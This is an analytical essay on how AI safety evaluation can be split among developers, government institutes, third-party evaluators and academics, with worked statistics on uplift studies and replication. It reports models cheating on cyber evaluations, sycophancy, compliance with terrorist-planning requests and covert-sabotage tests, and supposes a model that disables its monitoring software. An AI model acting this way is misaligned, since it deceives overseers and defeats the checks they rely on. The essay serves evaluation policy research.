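# Dividing AI evaluation among companies, governments, academics and independent evaluators, and combining the results

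## What an AI evaluation consists of, and who can carry out each part

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The model is the trained network, and the system also includes the filters, tools and software around it. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run evaluations before they release a product. Government institutes, specialist non-profits and university researchers test the same models. They sometimes do this before release and with the developer's help, but more often they have only the access any customer has. Developers use the results to decide on release and safeguards, and buyers and regulators use them to judge how far to rely on a model.

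This arrangement is recent. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed body to work on advanced AI safety in the public interest. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, AISI later recounted, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Britain and the United States signed an agreement on joint testing in April 2024, and by that November ten jurisdictions had formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping its initials. In September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would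 work inside the company, and six firms signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation produces a measurement, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who establishes whether the organisation's statements are accurate and whether it meets the applicable standards. If a developer claims that only a handful of employees can copy its model, an auditor has to look at access records and talk to staff, because testing the model can't show whether the claim is true. An auditor may also run evaluations.

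Certification goes further than either, because the certifier declares a product fit for use. To do that honestly, the certifier needs an agreed threshold for what is acceptable and a test accurate enough to determine whether the product meets it.

AISI doubted from the start that anyone had a test that could show a system was safe. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it said it did not aim to designate any system "safe" and described itself as a secondary check with no regulatory role. It made the point most fully in October 2024, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which said the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to give confident assurance of safety. A few weeks later, in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, it added that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

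The institute still appears to hold that view. The October 2024 post remains on its website, and no later title on AISI's blog announces a change. Two of its findings from the summer of 2026 give more reason for caution: models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and measured capability changed when testers raised the cap on the computation an AI agent could use. But its emphasis has changed, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) discusses supporting outside evaluators and "trusted adoption".

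Critics have attributed the same weakness to a different cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that AISI was failing to provide appropriate assurance, and that the remedy was testing in specific contexts of use, together with sector regulators and backed by statutory powers. On this view, better science alone would not be enough. The British government has meanwhile considered certification and accreditation schemes for AI assurance, none of which would declare an AI model safe. According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, it wants to begin with a professional certification framework for individuals and treats certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms as longer-term goals.

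### One evaluation in five steps

An evaluation of whether a model helps a novice with dangerous biology, for example, has five parts: stating how harm could arise, building a test, running it, interpreting the result, and deciding what to do. Different people can do different parts.

The work begins with a risk model, an account of the route from a capability to a harm. For the novice, it would describe the person (no laboratory training, ordinary equipment, an internet connection), where such a person usually fails, and what help would get them past those points. Early AISI work on misuse suggests looking at coaching and troubleshooting, where language models sometimes had an edge over web search. In many instances the two gave users broadly the same level of information. The risk model should also set a threshold in advance, so that nobody decides what a score means after seeing it. Much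 of the detail is secret, because it concerns specific paths to harm and the people who might take them. Without it, AISI argues, evaluators cannot translate test results into assessments of risk.

Next, someone has to build the test. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so the test must use a stand-in, and the builder must show that the stand-in is a fair one. A set of written questions is the cheapest option. AISI analysed language models' answers to 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This is decent evidence of what the models know, but weak evidence of what novices could do with their help, because novices also have to recognise a bad answer and work with their hands. A human uplift study is a closer stand-in. Researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only existing tools such as internet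 search, set both groups a harmless task that draws on similar skills, and compare how they do. AISI likens these studies to randomised controlled trials. They are slow and hard to design, so evaluators tend to start with question sets and save uplift studies for the cases that look worrying.

Much of the later disagreement depends on two parts of running the test, the harness and elicitation. The harness is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools and scores its answers. One example is AISI's open-source Inspect, which other governments and some developers also use. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out the model's best performance, since a capable model can look harmless if the evaluator does too little. It can involve rewording prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation, fine-tuning the model (training it further on similar tasks) or getting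 round its safeguards.

An evaluator who refines prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will report a score that is too high. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30%, kept unseen until the end, for the reported result.

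A released model may refuse many of the questions in a biology evaluation. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked that time but reveals little about what the model knows. AISI therefore wants access to both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse.

The next step is to interpret the results. In a hypothetical uplift study, 40 novices attempt a task using only internet search, and another 40 use the model as well. Ten of the first group and 16 of the second complete the task, so the success rates are 25% and 40% and the uplift is 15 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/40 + 0.40 × 0.60/40), or about 0.103, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly −5 to +35 points. The result is therefore consistent both with a model that gives no help and with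 one that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. The uplift could in principle even be negative, because a model that is often wrong may leave a novice worse off, as AISI noted of the models it tested in 2023.

Inferring the risk of a real attack from a harmless laboratory task requires judgement from people who know the biology and the likely attackers, because statistics cannot settle the question. The NAAIMES guidance leaves out interpretation, uplift studies and the building of new tests. The ten jurisdictions have so far agreed mostly on how to choose an existing test and run it well.

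The last step is the decision about release. A developer that demands proof of harm before acting would release the model in the invented study as it stands, whereas one that plans for the upper end of the interval would add safeguards first. Companies have tried to settle such choices in advance by publishing safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, counted twelve companies with such policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as the potential to facilitate biological weapons development. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models crossed the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own rules. AISI disclaims responsibility for release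 decisions.

### Who the parties are, and what each has and lacks

The developer has the most to work with: every version of the model, the training records, the results of earlier tests, and the staff who know best how to get good performance out of the model. But it lacks credibility. Brundage and colleagues identify two weaknesses in self-assessment. A company may fail to anticipate the outside risks of what it builds, and groupthink makes that worse. It also has a commercial interest in the result, and its safety team may be pressured to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

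A government institute has no product to sell. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that such institutes also have access to national security information that developers lack, which bears directly on the risk model for a biological attack. Some have substantial resources as well. The UK's AISI has listed £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. But an institute that relies on developers' permission to test their models can be refused. ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit that model to AISI before release, though it had given access to similar American organisations. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, only the week before.

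Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and its customers. Many specialise: SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology. A third-party evaluator that works inside a developer, with access to internal systems, documents or staff, is an embedded evaluator. Third-party evaluators offer depth in one subject and some independence from the company, but they run short of time and staff. NPR found that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, and that SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days to run, while full expert probing and uplift studies can take several weeks, so four days rules out the kind of study that would best answer the novice question. Britain's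 technology ministry, DSIT, reported in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* that assurance providers struggle to find talent and to keep pace with the technology.

Academics bring subject knowledge, training in research methods and, usually, freedom to publish what they find. They rarely see a model before its release, and a careful study may appear after the developer has replaced the model it describes.

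The organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital or a recruitment firm, knows what the system is for and how much harm a mistake would do, and nobody upstream does. NAAIMES gives the example of a hiring tool. One business may want it to catch every strong candidate, while another may want it to filter out weak ones, so the first would tolerate an error rate that the second would consider a failure. Few deployers, however, have the expertise to examine the underlying model, or access to its internals.

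Several of these parties tested OpenAI's GPT-5. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI both tested the model's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and its safeguards, while a Microsoft team tested content safety and psychosocial harms, among other things. The longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks.

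### The argument for splitting the work

The case for dividing evaluation among these parties rests on three premises:

1. No single party has enough access, expertise, independence and capacity to assess an advanced AI system alone.
2. Different parties have different parts of what the assessment needs.
3. Their findings can be combined.

If all three hold, dividing the work can produce an assessment that no party could produce alone. The following sections test each in turn.

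The first premise has the most support. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors with deep access because they distrust companies that evaluate themselves and would not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is less enthusiastic. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, in a mix that depends partly on how much expertise the developer has in house. This position addresses developers' lack of expertise but not their lack of independence, which hiring more experts will not solve.

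The second premise does not follow from the first, because all the parties might lack the same thing, and to some extent they do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. If nobody knows how to predict a model's behaviour in the world from its behaviour in tests, dividing the testing among several parties does not provide that knowledge.

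The third premise is the least secure. Two institutes may each report a biology score from a test set that the other has never seen, and they have good reasons to keep the questions secret. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to withhold such questions because they could help someone build a weapon, and because a model's score is no longer fair if it has trained on the test. It recommends publishing how the evaluator made and validated the test set, and sharing the contents only with vetted recipients who need them. Anyone else who combines the two scores cannot check that they measure the same thing.

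## Which party should do which evaluation

The parties' different strengths don't by themselves settle who should do which evaluation. In practice, developers have largely chosen what to test and which outsiders to give access, and outsiders have tested what they know best. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), is the fullest attempt to assign evaluations more deliberately. Its fifteen authors include people from AISI, SecureBio and the evaluator Apollo Research.

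The memo is about developing evaluations, from the risk model to the scoring rules. Who runs them is a separate decision, at least in principle.

### Who can build a test, and who should

Thurnherr and colleagues start from four ways to develop an evaluation, each with its own costs.

| Who develops it | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Information security, independence, access to classified material | Uses a lot of public resources and does little to help other evaluators grow |
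| An institute together with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified material | Uses a lot of public resources, plus the effort of coordination |
| Third parties on grants from governments, foundations or AI companies | Room for experiment, replication, a larger field of evaluators | Weaker quality control and less public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, weaker quality control and oversight |

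The best choice among these for a given evaluation depends on the risk and the method. The abstract mentions nine criteria, but the text numbers only eight, four for the risk and four for the method.

The first risk-related criterion is subject expertise, since even a simple set of questions may need a virologist to write it. The second is the sensitivity of the information. Some private staff hold security clearances, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult outside government, and impossible with the most secret material. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this, since much biological testing concerns ordinary laboratory troubleshooting and needs no clearance. The third is urgency. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. Finally, the more important it is to prevent an event, the more closely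 the test builder's incentives should match the public's. Where companies and third parties both have other incentives, government should do more.

Access to the model has the most parts of any method-related criterion. An evaluator can write a general question set without access to the model, but elicitation tuned to one model takes repeated work with that model. Access matters even more if the developer plans to let anyone download the trained model, because attackers could then fine-tune it and the people building misuse tests need to be able to do the same. A closed model might leak, so the memo suggests sometimes testing closed models as if they were open. Developers also restrict access more tightly before release than after. The other method-related criteria are the cost of development, technical skill, and verifiability, meaning how easily somebody else can establish that the test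 works. Good documentation, established standards and earlier replications make a test easier to verify.

The criteria are used to sort parties in two steps. The first step identifies who has the skills, clearances, access and money to build the evaluation. The second step narrows that group to the suitable parties, based on who would produce an effective test fastest, who is independent enough given the stakes, and, where a party's interests differ from the public's, whether and how quickly a public body would notice that the test didn't work. Companies can remain candidates because of this last consideration, since a developer with a conflict of interest may still build tests if somebody else can tell a good one from a bad one.

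Thurnherr and colleagues work through three examples:

1. Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, tested with near-complete access to the model's internals. This takes rare skills, possibly classified information and extensive access. Government institutes should build the test themselves, with help from the state's own weapons experts.
2. Help with biological weapons from unclassified information, tested with human uplift studies. The subject expertise is scarce, but the work needs no secrets and no special access to the model. Public bodies should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.
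3. Misuse for cyberattacks, tested by attacking the model from the outside, as a user would. Plenty of people outside government have the skills, and most of the information is unclassified. The recommendation is the same as for the uplift studies.

The potential harm is large in all three examples, but only the first goes to government. The division depends on secrecy and model access rather than severity. The examples therefore don't support having governments run every test for catastrophic risks themselves, or letting companies keep outsiders away from such tests.

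The uplift example depends on Thurnherr and colleagues' expectation that these studies will be relatively cheap to develop because they involve no lengthy technical process. That looks doubtful, since AISI, which has experience with such studies, found them slow and hard to design. If AISI is right, cost should be a main consideration in that example, and a modest grant programme will not produce many studies.

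### How nine other industries divide their audits

Much of the memo's reasoning about government comes from an earlier comparison of industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes. Eight were American and covered the airworthiness of civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the European Union's regime for large online platforms. The paper divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part.

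They then rated each industry as high, medium or low on seven factors:

- uncertainty about the risk
- potential harm to third parties
- public concern
- market concentration
- the cost of verifying what a company claims
- the sensitivity of the information
- the rarity of the skills

High counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. Aviation has three highs and four mediums, so its average is (3 × 3 + 4 × 2)/7, or 2.43. Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, at 2.66, and accounting and radio devices had the lowest, at 1.43. The ratings were based on rough measures, with Google News results used to estimate public concern and salaries used to estimate the rarity of skills.

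Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries where markets were concentrated and where harm, uncertainty, verification costs and sensitivity were high. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Independence is worth the lost efficiency when mistakes are dangerous and hard to spot. A public body can manage the workload if it has only a few firms to audit, but it could not examine every model of radio device.

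Stein and colleagues reach a similar split for AI. Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box tests examine its internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between. The researchers want public bodies, or experts those bodies appoint, to be directly involved in grey- and white-box tests for critical risks such as those to national security. Such tests can uncover ways to misuse a model, so the results are sensitive. The tests also follow no settled standard, which makes it hard to check somebody else's work from a report. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a government might be able to handle the number of tests.

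Private auditors could take on most of the rest under public oversight. Reviews of a company's governance and security resemble audits that other industries already buy, and standardised black-box benchmarks reveal little secret information. For the most demanding tests, Stein and colleagues suggest a mixed team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. They roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people on a single threat.

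Stein and colleagues compare how countries have arranged audits in nine industries, but they say they did not measure whether those arrangements work. They treat accounting as a low-risk regime that leaves most of the work to private firms. The Enron scandal happened under that regime, and they mention that financial auditors withheld information in that case. Advanced AI's average score ranges from 1.7, just above financial securities, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity, depending on the assumptions. The case for direct government testing therefore depends on already believing that AI belongs near the top of that range.

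The Oxford memo doesn't provide independent confirmation either, because it adapts the earlier framework and shares three authors with that paper (Stein, Trager and Amin Oueslati).

### Dividing by layer, by task and by draft

Both Oxford schemes divide the work mainly by secrecy and access. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, divides it into three layers according to how much of the system's context a test covers: the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its effects on society.

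In their misinformation example, a capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who uses the system and whether the application labels synthetic content, so someone has to study people using it. Whether the public then loses trust in shared media depends on wider conditions, such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. A model that does badly on the capability test could therefore cause little harm in a well-designed product, while one that does fairly well could cause a lot of harm if many people use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argued that evaluations of a model like GPT-4 reveal very little about the safety of an app built on it.

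Different layers suit different testers because the evidence for each is in a different place. A developer can test capability in-house, and a hospital that deploys the system can watch doctors use it. Effects on society appear across many products and over several years, so no single company is well placed to measure them. An academic team might need anonymised usage data to do so, as Stein and colleagues observe, and the companies hold that data.

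The Oxford memo's three worked examples all fall within the capability and interaction layers, and they give little guidance on who should study effects on society. The relevant skill for that work is social science, and a security clearance does not help with it.

Another distinction is between producing facts and analyzing them. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, made this distinction in a 2026 post about third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities and hiring people to break into a company's network both produce facts. Reviewing a developer's own report on the risk of sabotage, as METR did for Anthropic, means analyzing evidence that someone else produced.

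Buck doubts that the same organisation should both run tests and weigh the evidence. The skills seem very different. Companies will also probably report most of the facts that bear on a serious risk, with outsiders generating only a small share. The person weighing the evidence therefore works several steps away from whoever ran a given test, and gains little from sharing an employer with them. Buck finds it odd that well-known papers, such as *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two activities as one.

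Nuclear cybersecurity offers a precedent for Buck's division. In Stein and colleagues' account, the operators' internal auditors help collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it. The drawback is that the judge may know too little about the test. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that reading a result accurately can take extensive knowledge of how the evaluation was developed, including the technical approach and the level of access. An analyst who sees only a success rate can't tell whether a low figure reflects a safe model or weak elicitation. The division therefore requires detailed records of each test, and it suits standard tests better than improvised ones.

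*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Some participants argued that developers should be responsible for producing at least a baseline risk model, which outside evaluators should then validate, challenge or extend using independent information. The participants also wanted a rule that no organisation should audit a developer to which it has previously provided services.

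Having the developer write the first draft and an outsider review it gives most of the work to the party with most of the information. It also lets the developer choose first which harms count, and reviewers tend to comment on what a draft contains rather than what it omits. Independent information guards against this. A government institute that knows how real attackers behave can add an attack route that the company never considered, whereas a reviewer who has only the company's documents can do little more than check the reasoning. I expect the arrangement to work better if the outsider also lists a few harms before reading the developer's draft.

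### When two developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models, an arrangement that none of these schemes includes. A rival developer has the technical skill that governments and non-profits struggle to hire, and no reason to make the model look better than it is. It may have a reason to make the model look worse, so the two companies exchanged results before publishing.

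Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested four OpenAI models, mostly in simulated situations where a model could do something harmful. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed excessively with the user.

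OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both resisted attempts to extract hidden instructions about as well as OpenAI's best models, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.

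The exercise did bring in tests that the other company had not prioritised, such as Anthropic's whistleblowing scenarios, which OpenAI valued. But it also showed how much evaluation skill is specific to a particular model. Bowman and colleagues used a text-only harness they had built and optimised for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own tooling, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Similarly, some of OpenAI's test conversations came from people probing OpenAI's models for weaknesses, so replaying them against Claude could miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

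Access was also limited. Each company used the other's public API, with some external filters relaxed, to test models that customers were already using. The exercise is evidence that rivals can find problems in each other's released products, but not that they would give each other access to unreleased models. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because of the logistical effort, and thought that publishing test materials would scale better.

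### An urgent risk that only the developer can test

Suppose a developer's researchers notice, three weeks before a launch, that the new model can sometimes disable its monitoring software. Nobody outside the company has a suitable test, and building one requires tools that work only on the company's systems and people who have worked with the model for months.

The Oxford sort is hard to apply here because only the developer is capable of doing the evaluation, which leaves no candidates to choose between in the second step. The criteria also conflict. Urgency favours the developer, which can test fastest, but the criterion on incentives counts against it because a bad result would delay the launch. Greater severity makes this conflict worse, because the more harm the model could do next month, the more it matters that the test is both fast and honest.

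The solution is to split the evaluation along the line that Buck draws. The developer should build the test and start running it immediately, and an outside body should weigh the results. The outside body can also save time by checking bad news less than good news. If the developer reports that its model disables the monitor, the finding goes against its commercial interest, so there is little reason to wait for confirmation before adding safeguards. A report that the model is harmless deserves much more suspicion. To check it, a government institute could ask the developer to train a copy of the model to disable the monitor, and then see whether the test catches it. If the test misses the planted problem, a clean result on the real model is very weak evidence that the model is harmless.

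Until that check is done, a clean result should count as provisional. This is the weakest part of the solution, because calling a result provisional protects nobody if the company can launch anyway, as it usually can under voluntary arrangements.

The developer need not remain the only party with the skill to build such tests, though. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that special research interfaces and work on the company's own servers could let more people build them, and public bodies could require companies to provide that access. These measures take longer than three weeks, but they would help when the next model shows the same behaviour.

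### Objections to the schemes

One objection to having different parties build and run a test is that the two are often the same work. Thurnherr and colleagues concede much of this. Manual elicitation proceeds by trial and error on a particular model, so the builder may need as much access as the person who runs the final test. In the cross-test, tests that each company had developed around its own models did not transfer cleanly, which supports the objection. The best reply is to divide the work only where that is easy. For example, one party can write a set of biology questions and another can run it on ten models. But when a test depends on weeks of elicitation, the same team should probably build and run it, with the independent check afterwards.

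Another objection is that the criteria have no weights, so two officials could agree on every fact and still choose different parties. In a made-up case, both rate a developer 3 for speed, 3 for skill and 1 for independence, and a government institute 1, 2 and 3. With equal weights the developer wins by 7 points to 6, but if independence counts double, the institute wins by 9 to 8.

Thurnherr and colleagues say that their framework would help to make such decisions more systematic, but they do not claim that it is an algorithm. That is a fair defence of a checklist. With it, the two officials could at least see that they disagree about the value of independence and not about the developer's skill. Adding numbers would still require judgement. Stein and colleagues chose to give every factor the same weight in their averages, so a count of news stories matters as much as potential harm to third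 parties.

The strongest practical objection is that a public body can become a single point of failure. If one institute does all the tests that need classified information or deep access, those tests stop when it loses its budget, its staff or a developer's cooperation. Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release shows how quickly cooperation can lapse. Thurnherr and colleagues raise this danger themselves in light of falling public spending, and propose a larger and more diversely funded field of evaluators. They want governments to publish testing tools, accredit evaluators, temporarily take on some of their legal liability, and negotiate access to models for them. Government institutes have moved some way in this direction. NAAIMES (2026) wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators and called them "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

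More evaluators will help with the unclassified work, but much less with the classified tests, which private organisations often cannot do at all. Those tests would need a second public body with its own access, perhaps in an allied country. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider letting institutes in the countries where the leading developers are based run highly critical tests on behalf of other governments. That would save money and make good use of scarce access, but if a developer shut an institute out, every government that relied on it would lose its tests at the same time.

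## When to test the same thing twice and when to cover more ground

A second public body with its own access could replicate the first one's work by testing the same questions again, or it could test something else. Testing something else adds to coverage, the share of relevant risks, models and uses that anyone has tested. A team that spends a month checking another team's cyber result can't spend that month on a model nobody has examined.

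Replication can be more or less exact. Rerunning an evaluation with the same questions and software catches careless errors and chance results. A second team that uses a different method can also expose a flaw in the first team's method, but this takes longer.

### How many evaluators there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. They put METR at roughly 21–50 staff and Apollo Research at 15–20, while AISI reported over 100 technical staff. These figures are approximate and come from public information. Much of this capacity is in the United States and Britain. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on shared standards, were based in those two countries.

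Funding has grown quickly since then. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $15 million for 2026, split equally among three lines of work. In August 2026, it announced around $71 million in commitments raised over six months. The two sums aren't directly comparable because the commitments may cover several years, but METR has much more money than it expected.

According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, put more weight on funding, arguing that the field needs a viable business model. Both may be right, since a well-funded non-profit can struggle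 to hire even when the field as a whole is short of money.

Demand has meanwhile jumped. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR is also one of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo, another of the four, is sending six people, or 30–40% of its January headcount, for four months.

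Large consulting firms could bring people into AI evaluation from outside the field. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, though presumably only part of that will go to evaluation. For now, evaluators have to turn work down. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators choose work partly by how risky a system seems and partly by how much they expect to learn.

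### What gets tested, and what nobody tests

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) counts who reports on seven kinds of social impact, from bias to environmental harm. It excludes subjects such as biological weapons, and therefore most of what METR, Apollo and AISI do.

Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model. They added 248 later sources, mainly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. Volunteers with backgrounds in AI research then scored each report on each kind of impact. A report got 0 if it contained nothing relevant, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or reproduce the work. The criteria for costs were slightly different. Two people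 independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64, but the way Reuel and colleagues built the sample exaggerates this gap. They gave a developer 0 for every subject its report left out, while they included outsiders only on subjects those outsiders had published about. The developers' omissions are still informative.

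| Kind of impact | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Evaluations by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

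The last column counts one source's result for one model as one evaluation, so a single paper can be counted many times. Even so, about half of outside evaluations concern sensitive content. Developers also report on that subject more than any other. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, people who work for developers connected this to companies' fear of reputational damage. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

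Outside evaluators tend to study popular models, and they cover some subjects far more than others. For Anthropic's models, Reuel and colleagues found 101 outside evaluations of sensitive content, six of privacy and none of environmental costs. Even when a subject has hundreds of evaluations, very few of the results may have been checked. Two papers on hate speech, for example, may use different questions, model versions and definitions, in which case neither confirms the other.

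Almost nobody covers the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and adding outside evaluators would not change that on its own, because only the developer knows how many labellers it used, in which countries and for which tasks. Similarly, outsiders can't assess environmental impact without knowing how much computing power a company used and where. Developers' reporting on this fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. In these areas, a disclosure rule would probably achieve more than another team of testers.

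Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gave, not whether the test was sound. Even 1,388 well-described evaluations of a subject could rely on a few bad benchmarks.

Research on catastrophic risks is uneven as well. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders with non-public access concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, and that few had investigated whether a company's safeguards would stop a clearly specified attacker. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any leading company's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Some outsiders, such as METR, do test Chinese models after release. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that it carried out without the companies' involvement.

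### A worked example

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose one team has tested a model's cyber safeguards and a second team is available. If a problem exists, each team has a 60% chance of finding it and a 40% chance of missing it.

Suppose two teams test a model for the same cyber problem, and each would find it with probability 0.6. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and at least one finds it with probability 0.84. The second team therefore raises the probability of finding the problem by 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. Now suppose nobody has tested the model's privacy protections, a problem there is equally likely, and the second team would also find it with probability 0.6. Having the second team test privacy instead is better unless a cyber problem would do more than 0.60/0.24 = 2.5 times as much harm as a privacy problem.

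Assuming that the two teams' misses are independent probably overstates the value of the second test. Let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the teams always miss the same problems. Both teams then miss a problem with probability 0.16 + 0.24r. With r = 0.5 this is 0.28, so the chance that at least one team finds the problem falls from 0.84 to 0.72. The second team adds only 0.12 to that chance, and the cyber problem would have to be more than five times as harmful to justify repeating the test.

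If the detection probability p is the same in both areas, the break-even ratio of harms is 1/((1 − p)(1 − r)). When misses are independent, the ratio is 1.25 for p = 0.2 and 10 for p = 0.9, so repeating a weak test can be almost as useful as covering new ground. The best candidates for replication are therefore weak tests that a second team would carry out differently.

The result also depends on how easy the new area is to test. If the second team lacked the data it needed and had a 0.1 probability of finding a privacy problem, repeating the cyber test would be better even if a cyber problem did only half as much harm. This is roughly the situation with labellers' working conditions.

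The choice also depends on staff time, because building a test can take far longer than running it again. Suppose the repeat takes a quarter of the staff time that new ground would take. If misses are independent, the repeat adds 0.24, equivalent to 0.96 for the same staff time as new ground, which adds only 0.6. But the repeat is quicker because the second team reuses the first team's test, and reuse makes shared mistakes more likely. With r = 0.5, the equivalent figure falls to 0.48, so covering new ground is again the better choice.

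A second team can also raise false alarms. If each team wrongly reports a problem in 5% of sound models, and a report from either team counts as a finding, the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Testing two sound areas once each produces a false alarm somewhere just as often, so this alone doesn't favor covering more ground. Requiring both teams to agree would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but they would then catch only 36% of real problems.

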